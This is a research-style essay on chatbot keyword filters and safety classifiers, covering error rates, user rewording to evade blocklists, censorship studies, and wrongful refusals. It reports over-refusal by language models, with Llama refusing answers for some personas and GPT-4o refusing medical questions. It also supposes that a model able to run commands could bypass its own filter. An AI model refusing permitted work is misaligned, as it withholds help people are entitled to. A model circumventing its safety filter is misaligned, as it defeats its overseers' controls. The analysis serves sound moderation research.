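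Companies can estimate how often a filter is wrong by counting the ordinary conversations it blocks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so this is an upper limit on the added false positives. The result also shows that a narrow-topic filter can run on ordinary chats without stopping many of them.

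### Looking for rare crises

Some companies want filters to recognize users who may be in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change significantly because such conversations are hard to detect.

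In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Verily, report results for a filter the company makes. On 1,800 simulated messages, the filter detected 99.0% of crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of other messages.

If the filter checked each of 100,000 weekly users once, it would flag 149 of the 150 who show signs of suicidal planning and about 800 of the others, so about 16% of flagged users would be at risk. But users send more than one message. If each sent 40 and the filter's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag more than a quarter of the users who weren't at risk, and the share of flagged users who were at risk would fall below 1%.

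Even the 0.8% may be too low, because 91% of the crisis messages in the simulated data stated the danger directly, and the harmless ones were about things like appointments and insurance bills. Nelson and colleagues also tested the filter on 794 mental health messages from a collection published by NVIDIA. It caught nearly as many crises but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the harmless messages. The precision figures below use two base rates, the 2% from Nelson and colleagues' projections and OpenAI's 0.05% of messages.

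| Test messages | Crises caught | Harmless messages flagged | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.05% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Verily, simulated | 99.0% | 0.8% | 72% | 6% |
| NVIDIA | 98.2% | 14.1% | 12% | 0.3% |

The last column is somewhat too pessimistic. Verily's filter also looks for abuse, eating disorders and other crises, which together must be more common than signs of suicide alone. Most messages to a chatbot are also about topics like recipes or spreadsheets, which are easier to recognize as harmless than messages about mental health. Still, precision at these base rates is low enough that what happens after a flag matters. Showing a helpline number to ten people who don't need it does little harm. Nelson and colleagues say that false alarms rule out fully automatic use, and recommend that people review the flags.

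### Word lists and classifiers on the same text

In one of the few direct comparisons, language-model classifiers made more mistakes than word lists, even though the classifiers can take account of context. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, collected what teenagers typed on their phones, with their knowledge, including messages and web searches. Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 participants and found that 749 (0.44%) were related to suicide.

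| Method | Suicide-related entries caught | Precision | Harmless entries flagged (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list made for teenagers | 86% | 57% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 36% | 0.7% |

The word list had some advantages because the researchers had adapted it to other entries from teenagers' phones, while GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had only a few examples in its prompt. Older word lists not designed for teenagers did worse than either. The result is therefore stronger evidence for adapting a filter to its users than for any general conclusion about word lists and classifiers. It's also relevant to chatbots because people write to them in the same informal way.

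Neither method could reliably distinguish jokes from threats. Bloom and colleagues had staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list flagged in one group of teenagers. Only about half were related to suicide, and an estimated 14.5% of those expressed a real and current intention or act by the writer. Many of the others were remarks like "missed the bus kms", where "kms" stands for "kill myself". If the purpose is to find teenagers in danger, fewer than one in ten flags was correct.

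A word list can be improved by measuring which words actually predict harm. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a filter for school chatbots that began with about 20,000 keywords. Blocking every match would have caused too many false positives, so they gave each word a score:

score = (*U* + 1) / (*U′* + 1) ÷ [(*S* + 1) / (*S′* + 1)],

where *U* and *U′* are the numbers of unsafe examples with and without the word, and *S* and *S′* are the same for safe examples. Suppose "feelings" appears in 12 of the railway's 20 harmful messages and 6 of its 980 harmless ones. Its score is about 200. If "feeling" appears in 10 harmful messages and 30 harmless ones, its score is only about 31.

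In the school filter, only the highest-scoring words block a message on their own. A classifier checks the other messages, and doubtful questions go to the chatbot with instructions on how to answer them safely. This design relies less on the word list, but Fei and colleagues don't report how many false positives it prevents.

### How current classifiers perform

Results for classifiers built to screen chatbots vary a great deal, both between classifiers and for any one of them. *PGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba on its own classifier, compares several on two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest contains dangerous-sounding words in innocent contexts, and OR-Bench also tests for needless refusals. The last column shows how often the classifiers flagged harmless replies, averaged over both sets.

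| Classifier | XSTest prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 1.1% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 10.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.9% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

WildGuard is the best of the four on XSTest and the worst on OR-Bench, so a company couldn't reliably choose among them using either test alone. All four made fewer mistakes on replies than on prompts, probably because a harmless answer removes doubt about what an odd question meant. This favors screening replies, although some other classifiers in the comparison didn't follow the pattern.

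How often a filter flags ordinary text depends on the text. Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, but 13% of those in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. *PGuard* treats both sets as harmless, though some of the WildChat prompts may have been flagged correctly. A company could therefore quote the Alpaca figure accurately while its filter blocked about one in eight real messages.

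A classifier that rarely flags harmless prompts can still miss many harmful ones. *ExpGuard* (2026) adjusted classifiers so that each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then measured what share of harmful questions about finance, medicine and law they caught. Three versions of Meta's Llama Guard caught between 23% and 38%, and NVIDIA's Aegis Guard caught 44%. These classifiers date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

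*Safety-Flag* (2026) found a similar trade-off. General-purpose language models used as moderators wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items on average. Four dedicated classifiers had lower rates, but they could miss more harm of kinds they weren't designed to detect. One general-purpose model with few false alarms let through the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools," which contains no slur.

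The best recent classifiers clearly outperform simple word matching on XSTest, a test where a word list would do especially badly. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its classifier, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which it had not been trained on.

Another way to reduce false positives is to have a second filter check whatever the first one flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the successor to Anthropic's earlier system, uses this approach. A small classifier that reads the model's internal activity screens every exchange, and a combination of classifiers that needs more compute examines the suspicious ones.

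The railway company's filter flagged 16 harmful messages and 49 harmless ones. If a second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 13 of the harmful messages and 2 or 3 of the harmless ones. Precision would rise from 25% to 84%, while the share of harmful messages missed would rise from 20% to 36%. The gain in precision depends on the two filters making different mistakes. If both flag the word "feeling", the second will confirm many of the first one's errors, and harmless chats, such as the one with the saddle customer, will still be shut down.

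## How people and models rephrase around blocked words

A filter's error rates describe how it performed on test messages. Once the filter is running, some users change their wording, and the error rates can get worse even if the filter stays the same. This especially affects word lists, because a list covers only some of the many ways to express a thought.

Each shutdown also gives the user a clue about what to change. Suppose the railway company's filter matches whole words and closes a chat over "I have a feeling the saddle won't fit". The customer opens a new chat, writes "I doubt the saddle will fit", and gets an answer. She only wanted to know about the luggage rack, but someone who enjoys provoking the chatbot could also learn from a shutdown how to rephrase a message.

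In the earlier examples, the company's filter missed 20% of harmful messages in familiar wording and 90% of those in new wording. If users start phrasing half of the harmful messages in new ways, the filter will miss 55% of them (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90%). Out of 1,000 messages, it will catch 9 of the 20 harmful ones instead of 16, but it will still block 49 harmless ones, so its precision will fall from 25% to 16%. The log will contain 58 blocks instead of 65, so the staff might think the chatbot's behavior has improved.

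The company can add the new wordings to the list, but its staff first have to find them in chats the filter didn't flag, and each new entry can cause more false positives.

Most of the evidence on rewording comes from social media and from censorship in China, where human readers have to recognize the new wording. In a chatbot, only the model has to process it, and language models usually handle paraphrases well. Rewording is therefore probably easier in a chatbot than this evidence suggests.

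### Respelled hashtags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram tried to make posts that promote eating disorders harder to find. Users label posts with hashtags so that others can search for them, and Instagram stopped showing results for some of these tags. For other tags, it showed a warning and links to sources of help. Posts with the banned tags stayed up, and people could still use those tags in new posts.

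Chancellor and colleagues (2016) analyzed 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 in *Thyghgapp*, a study of communities that treat eating disorders as a lifestyle. The title respells "thighgap", one of the banned tags. People largely stopped using the banned tags but replaced them with altered spellings, which became more complex over time. According to Georgia Tech's account of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, the 17 tags that Instagram had restricted had an average of 40 variants each, and "thighgap" had 107. Instagram would have needed to restrict nearly 700 tags to keep up.

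The new tags drew 15% to 30% more likes and comments than the original ones. Posts with the new tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested that the new spellings gave people more to look at. A search had previously returned only the tag someone typed, but now it also brought up dozens of uncensored variants.

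Georgia Tech concluded in its headline that banning words "makes it worse". The study can't establish this because it compares posts before and after the ban without a similar group whose tags Instagram left alone. Instagram was growing quickly in those years, which could have increased likes and comments on all kinds of posts.

The people who used the new spellings may also have differed from those who didn't. Suppose that before a ban, one in five members is very committed and gets 13 likes per post, while the others get 10, for an average of 10.6. If only the committed members learn the new spellings, posts with the new tags will average 13 likes, or 23% more, even though nobody gets more likes per post than before. Committed members may also have written more about self-harm all along.

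The study also couldn't count people who searched for a banned tag, found nothing and gave up, who are the people the ban was most likely to help. Instagram could have measured the ban's effect properly by banning a randomly chosen half of the tags and comparing what happened to the people who had used each half.

The evidence that users changed their spelling is much stronger than the evidence that the ban did harm. A fall in the use of listed words is therefore also a poor measure of a keyword shutdown's success. The railway company's customers might stop writing "feelings" but keep asking about the chatbot's inner life.

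### Posts without any tag

Some posts needed no new spelling because they had no hashtag. In *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) looked for posts promoting eating disorders without searching by hashtag. She found 74 public Instagram accounts through their names and profiles, and 50 Tumblr blogs through the site's recommendations. Of the 2,612 posts she analyzed, only 779 (30%) had a hashtag.

She deliberately chose accounts that people could find without tags, so this isn't an estimate for either site as a whole. But even a complete list of tags and their respellings would have missed 70% of these posts.

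Tumblr's recommendations also worked against its warnings. When Gerrard followed the topic of bulimia, Tumblr displayed a message offering support and, below it, a promise that "all the best things about bulimia" would appear on her home page. Similarly, Bing Chat suggested a question about its feelings to a reporter, then ended the chat when the reporter asked it.

A chatbot filter can check the whole message, which gives it more text to screen than Instagram's tag bans had. But a word list still misses any message that contains none of its words, just as a tag ban misses an untagged post.

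### Connections that break at a word

The Great Firewall of China, a network filter, is the closest match to a keyword shutdown. When it detects a listed word in unencrypted web traffic, it signals both computers to end the connection. It then disrupts traffic between them for a time, even if their later messages contain no listed word.

Crandall, Zinn and colleagues (2007), in *ConceptDoppler*, tested how consistently China's internet keyword filter worked. For 72 hours in February 2007, they repeatedly sent a Chinese web server requests containing "FALUN", from the name of the banned religious movement Falun Gong. At some times of day, more than a quarter of the requests got through, possibly because the network was busy. In another test, they sent the word to 296 servers and found that 84 of them (28%) were on routes with no filtering. When the filter reacted, it kept the two computers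 from communicating for 90 seconds.

The researchers compared the filter to a panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They argued that it only needs to catch enough forbidden words to make people censor themselves. This may well work when people fear their government, but a railway customer has much less to fear from a closed chat.

Crandall and colleagues also found 122 blocked terms, including "conversion rate" and the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The end of the state's Chinese name is pronounced "falun", so the censors may have blocked it by accident when they listed a respelling of Falun Gong's name.

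Fourteen years later, Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?*, got similar results with computers inside and outside China. The filter missed up to 25% of requests that should have triggered it and reacted to 1% to 3% of requests that should not have. The lockout still lasted 90 seconds, but on routes out of China it blocked only 50% to 75% of harmless requests during that time.

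A 90-second lockout makes it harder for users to work out which word triggered it. If someone rewords a request and it fails again, the new wording may also contain a blocked word, or the 90 seconds may not be over. When users can start a new chat immediately, a second failure points more clearly to the new wording.

Of 451 English and simplified Chinese keywords that an earlier study had found on the list in 2014, only 78 still triggered the filter consistently. Those 78 concerned permanently sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, while many of the new keywords referred to recent events, such as the coronavirus pandemic. A list can therefore become outdated as the news changes, even if nobody tries to get around it.

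Rambert and colleagues repeated their tests every week for a month to try to measure how often the censors updated the list. They saw only one or two changes that month from a computer in Guangzhou, but almost 1,000 a week from one in Pittsburgh. Some of these may have been inconsistencies in the filter instead of real updates.

In traffic from one computer in Beijing, the filter blocked 1,221 phrases from the researchers' lists because they contained one or more of just 68 shorter strings. "June Fourth", the date of the Tiananmen crackdown, accounted for more than half of the blocked phrases. A short entry like this is hard to avoid by rewording the rest of the sentence, but it also matches innocent text. The filter blocked any web address containing "falundafa.org", a Falun Gong site, even when it was part of a longer name that belonged to no real site. The railway company's search for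 "sad" likewise mistakenly matched "saddle".

Censors also try to keep up with coded references. One Chinese chat program's keyword list included "Eight-Nine-Six-Four", a code for 4 June 1989, spelled out in Russian. Nicknames can put innocent subjects on a list. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate speech research, mentions that China censored Winnie-the-Pooh after people compared the character to Xi Jinping.

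The network filter's 25% miss rate doesn't apply to chatbots. Many of the misses probably happened because equipment was busy or traffic took unfiltered routes, whereas a company that screens messages on its own servers can check every message against its list. But its list would become outdated in much the same way, and the short entries would match just as much innocent text.

### Homophones on Weibo

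On Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, some users replace a censored word with one that sounds the same. This is easier in Chinese than in English because many characters share a sound. A well-known example is "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmonize", a slang term for censorship.

*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) tested how well homophones evade censorship on Weibo. The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and used a program to make a second version of each, substituting homophones for the words they believed had caused the censorship. They posted both versions from new accounts and tracked the posts for 48 hours.

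| Result | Original posts | Posts with homophones |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posted by the researchers | 608 | 608 |
| Appeared on the site | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Average time before individual removal | 1.3 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Homophones helped slightly more posts appear, and the homophone posts that Weibo removed individually lasted three times as long as the originals it removed that way. But after two days, about the same number of posts had disappeared from each group. The threefold difference is also less certain than it looks because it depends on only 31 original posts. Most of the other missing originals disappeared because Weibo had blocked or frozen the accounts that posted them.

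The researchers then showed the altered posts to 22 native Chinese speakers, with three people reading each post. For 605 of the 608 posts, most readers said they had no difficulty understanding the content. However, they correctly guessed all the original words in only 30% of readings, and at least half of them in 60%. The researchers had also told them that some words were homophones, which readers on Weibo wouldn't be told.

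Weibo could have banned the homophones too. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated that this would have blocked about 20 million innocent posts a day, or 20% of all posts. The estimate is rough because it counts a post more than once if it matches several keywords, which makes it too high, and includes only one typical homophone per keyword, which makes it too low. Checking the posts by hand instead would have taken about 15 hours of work a day for each keyword.

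Weibo employs many human censors, which is probably why the altered posts survived no better in the end. Usually nobody reads a chatbot's replies before the user does, so a reworded message that gets past the filter takes effect immediately. The few hours gained on Weibo would more than cover a five-minute chat.

### Coded language in everyday use

This kind of rewording is common enough to have a name, "algospeak". *Stronger Together* gives examples such as "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide" and "seggs" for "sex". *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) adds "leg booty community", which TikTok users write instead of "LGBT community".

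People often use substitutes such as "unalive" to discuss legitimate subjects that they expect a platform to suppress. Someone writing about a relative's suicide may choose the word for the same reason as someone encouraging suicide. A filter meant to detect users in danger could miss both if it lists only the standard words. People who get used to writing this way on social media may also do it with a chatbot whose filter they have never encountered.

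The more people disguise a message, the harder it becomes for others to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, studied this trade-off with 20 false statements about COVID-19. They produced 700 sentences by altering roughly 10% to 50% of the words in each statement, using seven kinds of alteration. They then asked seven language models whether each sentence contained misinformation and, separately, to restore the original words.

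Detection fell as the number of altered words rose, and the trend was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration. Restoring the words also became harder. For GPT-4o mini, the decline was significant for six of the seven kinds of alteration. Rewording also lowers detection by filters that protect AI systems.

The study used models in place of human readers, so it doesn't show how heavily a sentence can be disguised before people stop understanding it. Readers who share the writer's jokes and slang can probably understand more than a model that sees one sentence on its own. Fillies and colleagues also expect the limit to vary with how much the writer and reader have in common.

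### When moderation does change behavior

Other research suggests that platforms with strong moderation have less harmful content. Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, compared discussions of eating disorders on Twitter, TikTok and Reddit. At the time, TikTok sent people who searched for content promoting anorexia to mental health resources, and Reddit had banned forums that promoted eating disorders. Twitter had similar rules but enforced them loosely.

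The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets, nearly 15,000 TikTok videos and about 400,000 Reddit posts and comments. People on all three platforms vented their feelings and received support. Twitter was the only platform where the researchers found tight, isolated communities that glorified anorexia. Content on TikTok and Reddit focused more on recovery.

In After Babel's *How Social Media Pushes Vulnerable Teens Toward Eating Disorders*, Lerman writes that even misspelled tags on TikTok mostly led to content about recovery. But her two examples are misspellings of "recovery" and "awareness", which we would expect to lead to that kind of content.

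This is evidence that moderation doesn't always drive people into something worse. But it compares whole platforms, which differ in users, formats and recommendation systems as well as rules. The researchers also used the same search terms on TikTok and Twitter, so if strict moderation had led TikTok users to disguise their words more, the search would have missed more of the harmful content there. The editors of After Babel likewise write that such content still exists on strictly moderated platforms but is "somewhat more hidden".

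Better evidence comes from Reddit, which closed several forums for harassment in 2015. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied two of them, a racist forum and one for ridiculing fat people that had more than 150,000 subscribers. They compared members of the banned forums with similar users elsewhere on Reddit, which helps separate the effect of the ban from site-wide changes. The Instagram study couldn't do this.

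More of the members than expected left Reddit, and those who stayed reduced their use of hate words by at least 80%. Many moved to other forums on the site, but the use of hate words in those forums didn't change significantly. The researchers note that some of the hateful behavior may have moved to other websites.

The 80% figure also depends on lists of words that the researchers took from posts written before the ban. After removing ambiguous terms by hand, they had 18 words for one forum and 23 for the other. If former members later expressed the same hatred in new words, the lists wouldn't have detected it. Some of the listed words may also have been the forums' own slang, which people had less reason to use elsewhere. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, a study of Reddit bans by Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues, treats a forum's distinctive vocabulary as a mark of the community rather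 than a measure of harmful speech. It describes the evidence on such bans as mixed.

Still, new vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Besides blocking words, closing a forum removes the audience that rewarded hateful posts, the moderators who encouraged them and the place where members could teach each other new terms. Instagram's tag ban left the accounts and their followers in place, so a new spelling could spread among them.

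A chatbot user has no such community inside the chat. A keyword shutdown ends the current conversation, but the user can immediately open another with the same model. In this respect, the shutdown is closer to Instagram's ban than to Reddit's. Suspending someone's account after repeated violations, as Chinese chatbot providers must be prepared to do, is more like closing a forum.

### Rewording by the user and by the model

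These studies are about people who choose different words. In a chatbot, the model also writes, and its replies can unintentionally get past a blocklist.

Suppose the railway chatbot tends to be rude to anyone who asks about its inner life. It might reply, "I do have feelings, and you're hurting them with your stupidity," or "If you could read a timetable, you wouldn't need to talk to me." Both replies come from the same disposition, but only the first contains a listed word. The second avoids the list even though the model isn't hiding anything, because most ways to be rude don't require the word "feelings". Similarly, most of BlenderBot's offensive replies contained no banned word.

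Some insults will get through when users try again, even if nobody rewords anything on purpose. In an earlier example, 100 questions about feelings produced 70 polite replies, 20 insults with a listed word and 10 insults without one. If the filter screens only replies, a customer who asks once has a 10% chance of seeing an insult and a 20% chance of a closed chat. If she asks again after every closed chat until she gets an answer, the chance that the answer is an insult rises to 10 / (70 + 10), or 12.5%.

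This matches the rate for the model that the company trained with a large penalty for listed words, even though the persistent customer hasn't changed the model's weights.

The customer can also learn from a closed chat, because she remembers what she wrote and can tell other people. The model normally starts the next chat with the same weights and none of the old conversation, so it doesn't learn from the shutdown. It could start to avoid the listed words if the company penalized them in training, and a model that can run commands might use them to bypass the filter.

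A user's choice of words can also affect the model's. If a customer asks about "moods" instead of "feelings", the reply will probably mention moods too. When a company checks both messages and replies against the same list, the new wording can get past both checks, so they are less independent than they seem.

To find out whether customers or the model are changing their wording, the railway company could repeat its original 100 questions every month and have people judge the replies without looking at the word list. Suppose the model still gives 30 insults, but only 5 contain a listed word, compared with 20 before. Because the questions are the same, the model must be wording its insults differently, perhaps because of training or a new hidden instruction. If the results haven't changed but more customers are complaining about insults, the staff should look at how customers now phrase their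 questions. They could add those phrases to the list, but the model would still insult people in 30 of its replies to the original 100 questions.

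## What users gain and lose when conversations are cut off

When the railway company's filter stops an insult, the customer doesn't have to read it, even though the model hasn't changed. This is the main argument for keyword shutdowns. But the number of stopped insults doesn't show how many people are better off, since one customer may have been provoking the chatbot for fun and another may get the same insult in her next chat.

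To measure the benefit, researchers have to track people instead of messages. Two Oxford researchers did this for home internet filters, which parents use to keep pornography from their children.

### Do teenagers in filtered homes see less?

*Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) compared young people in homes with and without a filter. The first sample included 13,176 pairs of parent and child from a 2010 survey in 25 countries, most of them in the EU. Interviewers asked parents whether they used a filter. The children, aged 11 to 16, answered a paper questionnaire about what they had seen in the past year and sealed it in an envelope.

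| Seen in the past year | No filter | Filter | Households with filters per young person spared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nudity | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 |
| "Private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 |

The last column is 1 divided by the difference between the two percentages. For nudity, the difference is 5.7 percentage points, so 17 households would have to use a filter for one young person to avoid seeing it that year. Doctors use the same calculation to find how many patients they must treat to help one. The results ranged from 17 to 77 households depending on the material. Przybylski and Nash wanted a figure below 10, so they concluded that the benefit was too small to matter in practice.

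Filters do poorly by that standard when the harm is rare. Only 3.7% of young people without a filter had seen violent sexual material, so even a perfect filter would have to be installed in 27 households to spare one young person. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography, new research finds* (2018) attributed more than 99.5% of the statistical variance in whether a young person saw such material to factors other than filters. But in the same data, the proportion who had seen any of the material was 29% lower in homes with filters.

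But age probably explains some of that 29%. Among 11-year-olds, 29% had a filter at home and 7.5% had seen sexual material, compared with 15% and 35% among 16-year-olds. With equal numbers of children at each age, this pattern alone would produce a gap in exposure of about 3 percentage points between homes with and without filters, even if the filters did nothing. The actual gap was 6.7 points.

The second study avoided most of this problem because all the young people were 14 or 15. Przybylski and Nash surveyed 1,004 of them in Britain, along with their caregivers, and registered their analysis plan before collecting the data. In the previous six months, 39.4% of those with a filter had seen some kind of sexual material, compared with 39.1% of those without. The differences for nudity, "private parts" and people having sex were not significant either.

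The exception was violent pornography, which more teenagers had seen in homes with filters (13.6%) than in homes without them (7.0%). Filters seem unlikely to have caused this. Some parents may have turned on a filter after discovering what their child was watching, but the survey can't show which came first.

The second study rules out the 10-point reduction that Przybylski and Nash were looking for, but it could have missed a 5-point reduction. With about 1,000 families, the uncertainty in the overall comparison is roughly 6 percentage points either way. Przybylski and Nash nevertheless call the study conclusive evidence that filters don't protect young people.

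Both studies also relied on what people reported. Parents may believe a filter is on when it isn't, and teenagers may forget or conceal what they have seen. Their answers could also have included films or health pages. Some teenagers probably saw the material on a friend's phone, which a home filter doesn't cover.

A chatbot company's filter works wherever the user is, so we expect it to affect what people see in that chatbot more than a filter that works only in certain places would. But people can switch to another chatbot, so the effect on what they see overall could be much smaller.

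The household figures don't apply to chatbots, but the same method could be used to test a chatbot filter. The railway company could turn its filter on for a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare how many in each half read an insult, how many bought their ticket and how many gave up. Przybylski and Nash recommend experiments of this kind for home filters too.

### Health information and stricter settings

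The railway filter blocks about three harmless messages for every insult it stops. What people lose through these mistakes depends on what they were trying to find out. *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, 2002, in the medical journal JAMA) measured the loss for teenagers looking up health questions. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a charity that publishes sexual health information online, paid for the study.

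The researchers searched for 24 health topics as teenagers would, then ran six searches for pornography. They found 2,467 health sites and 516 pornographic sites in the results, and added 586 popular health sites for teenagers. They tested six filters common in schools and libraries and one for home computers, each at two or three settings. The figures for sexual health come from AP's *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites*.

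| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health sites blocked | Sexual health sites blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% | 9% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% | 27% for condoms, 20% for safe sex |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% | 50% |

The most restrictive setting blocked about 20 more of the 516 pornographic sites than the least restrictive one, and about 690 more of the health sites. The comparison is a little unfair because the strict setting was also meant to block hate speech, violence and gambling. Each additional topic brought its own false matches, and we would expect the same if the railway company added drugs, violence and religion to its list as a precaution.

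The filter setting mattered much more than the product. At the least restrictive setting, every product blocked 0.6% to 2.3% of health sites. KFF's summary, *See No Evil* (2002), concluded that filters could stop pornography without significantly limiting health information, as long as nobody used the strictest setting. However, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*, only one of 20 school districts and library systems in an accompanying survey used the least restrictive setting.

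PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reports that even the mildest filter setting blocked about one in ten harmless results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". A teenager wondering whether he was gay would have run into the filter repeatedly, while one researching diabetes would hardly have noticed it. Pages blocked at the strict settings included a government fact page about genital herpes and a Princeton University site on emergency contraception.

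Richardson pointed out that people who have no internet at home and rely on filtered computers in schools and libraries are also at highest risk for some of the conditions they might look up. Many teenagers are too embarrassed or too worried about confidentiality to ask a doctor about sex.

These products are more than 20 years old and judged websites, so their percentages are weak evidence about chatbots. But people also ask chatbots questions they would rather not ask a person. A keyword list containing "condom" would end a chat with someone asking how to use one, just as it would with someone asking for pornography.

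### James Bond and the finance list

Something close to a keyword shutdown was already frustrating chatbot users in 2021. *CASPR* (Basu, Wang et al., 2021) describes a talking chatbot built at the University of Texas at Dallas for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition. The rules required bots to filter out offensive remarks and anything potentially sensitive about alcohol, disability, finance, law, emergencies, medicine, politics, psychology, religion, sex, society or violence, so the team compiled a long blocklist.

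CASPR refused to continue the conversation when users mentioned James Bond, because a bond is also a financial product. Its keyword list also caught "share", "oh my god" and "Chinese food". The bot was supposed to chat about films, so a fan of the Bond films could easily trigger the filter while using it as intended.

After that, most of the team's work on the filter went into making it less strict. The team compiled a second list of phrases to let through, including terms about COVID-19. It used its name-recognition software to treat "James Bond" as a single unit, so that "bond" no longer matched. It also trained a classifier to recognize factual questions and let all of them through. This last change is riskier than the others because a question about a lethal dose is also factual.

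When the filter did give a stock reply, a joke sometimes kept people from leaving. Basu and colleagues collected 272 clean jokes for the bot to tell after several offensive remarks in a row. They found the jokes especially helpful with people frustrated by the generic replies. Users' average rating rose from 1.5 to about 3 during the competition, but the team was adding other features at the same time, so we can't tell how much the jokes or the looser filter contributed.

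CASPR dealt with small talk, so a user wrongly stopped from discussing James Bond lost very little. The same kind of mistake is more serious when the user is asking about an illness or thinking of suicide.

### Wrongful refusals in current chatbots

Language models now rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 questions in each of nine languages to four commercial models. GPT-4o refused about 16 of the 3,600 (0.44%). Fourteen of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu, and none were in English or German. GPT-5.4 refused about two, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

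*HealMed* counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained nothing substantive, so a vague reply with one useful fact would not have counted. Still, a company that added a medical keyword filter to one of these models would be introducing refusals where the model rarely refuses.

#### Identity

Refusals are more common and less evenly spread when the subject is someone's identity. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had language models play women with different demographic characteristics and answer 20 survey questions about abortion. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, refused outright. Its refusal rate ranged from 8.3% to 10.2% across three runs with 627 personas each.

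The model refused to answer for 8.1% of the White personas and 75.0% of those whose race was given as "Other". Every persona got the same questions, so the descriptions must have affected whether the model answered. The "Other" group must have been small, since the overall refusal rate was only about 9%, and no real woman was turned away. One common reason given for refusing was that some answer options stigmatized people who had had abortions, although the questions were about the simulated women's own views.

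Classifiers have a related problem with words for groups of people. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services, which relied heavily on identity terms such as "Jews", "Muslims" or "gays". The services tended to block harmless descriptions and replies to hate speech when these contained such terms, and to miss hateful messages that used coded language instead.

Higher false-flag rates for one group don't necessarily show that a classifier is biased against that group, because the sentences tested may also differ between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that one language model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. When the test used the same sentences and changed only the group, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a wide margin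 of uncertainty (0.2 to 7.8).

Most of the original gap came from sentences containing slurs that members of a group use among themselves. Eight of the 13 harmless statements about Black people that GLM flagged were of this kind, and the test included such sentences for only some groups. The gap is therefore little evidence that GLM treats identical sentences differently depending on the group. But a blocklist containing such a slur would still cut off someone who talks this way with friends every time they used the word with a chatbot.

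Sexual vocabulary causes similar problems. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared a blocklist that removes any text containing a listed sexual term with three classifiers designed to screen chatbots, and found that the classifiers' verdicts correlated with the blocklist's. Some correlation is expected because pornography contains sexual words. But earlier research had shown that such lists also remove harmless writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, and a classifier that relies on the same words could repeat those mistakes.

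#### Suicidal thoughts

The clearest recent measurements concern people who say they are suicidal. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) tested eight models on 3,247 social media posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or mentioned self-harm. The study counted a response as a refusal if the model declined to respond, only referred the person elsewhere, or replied generically without engaging with the post.

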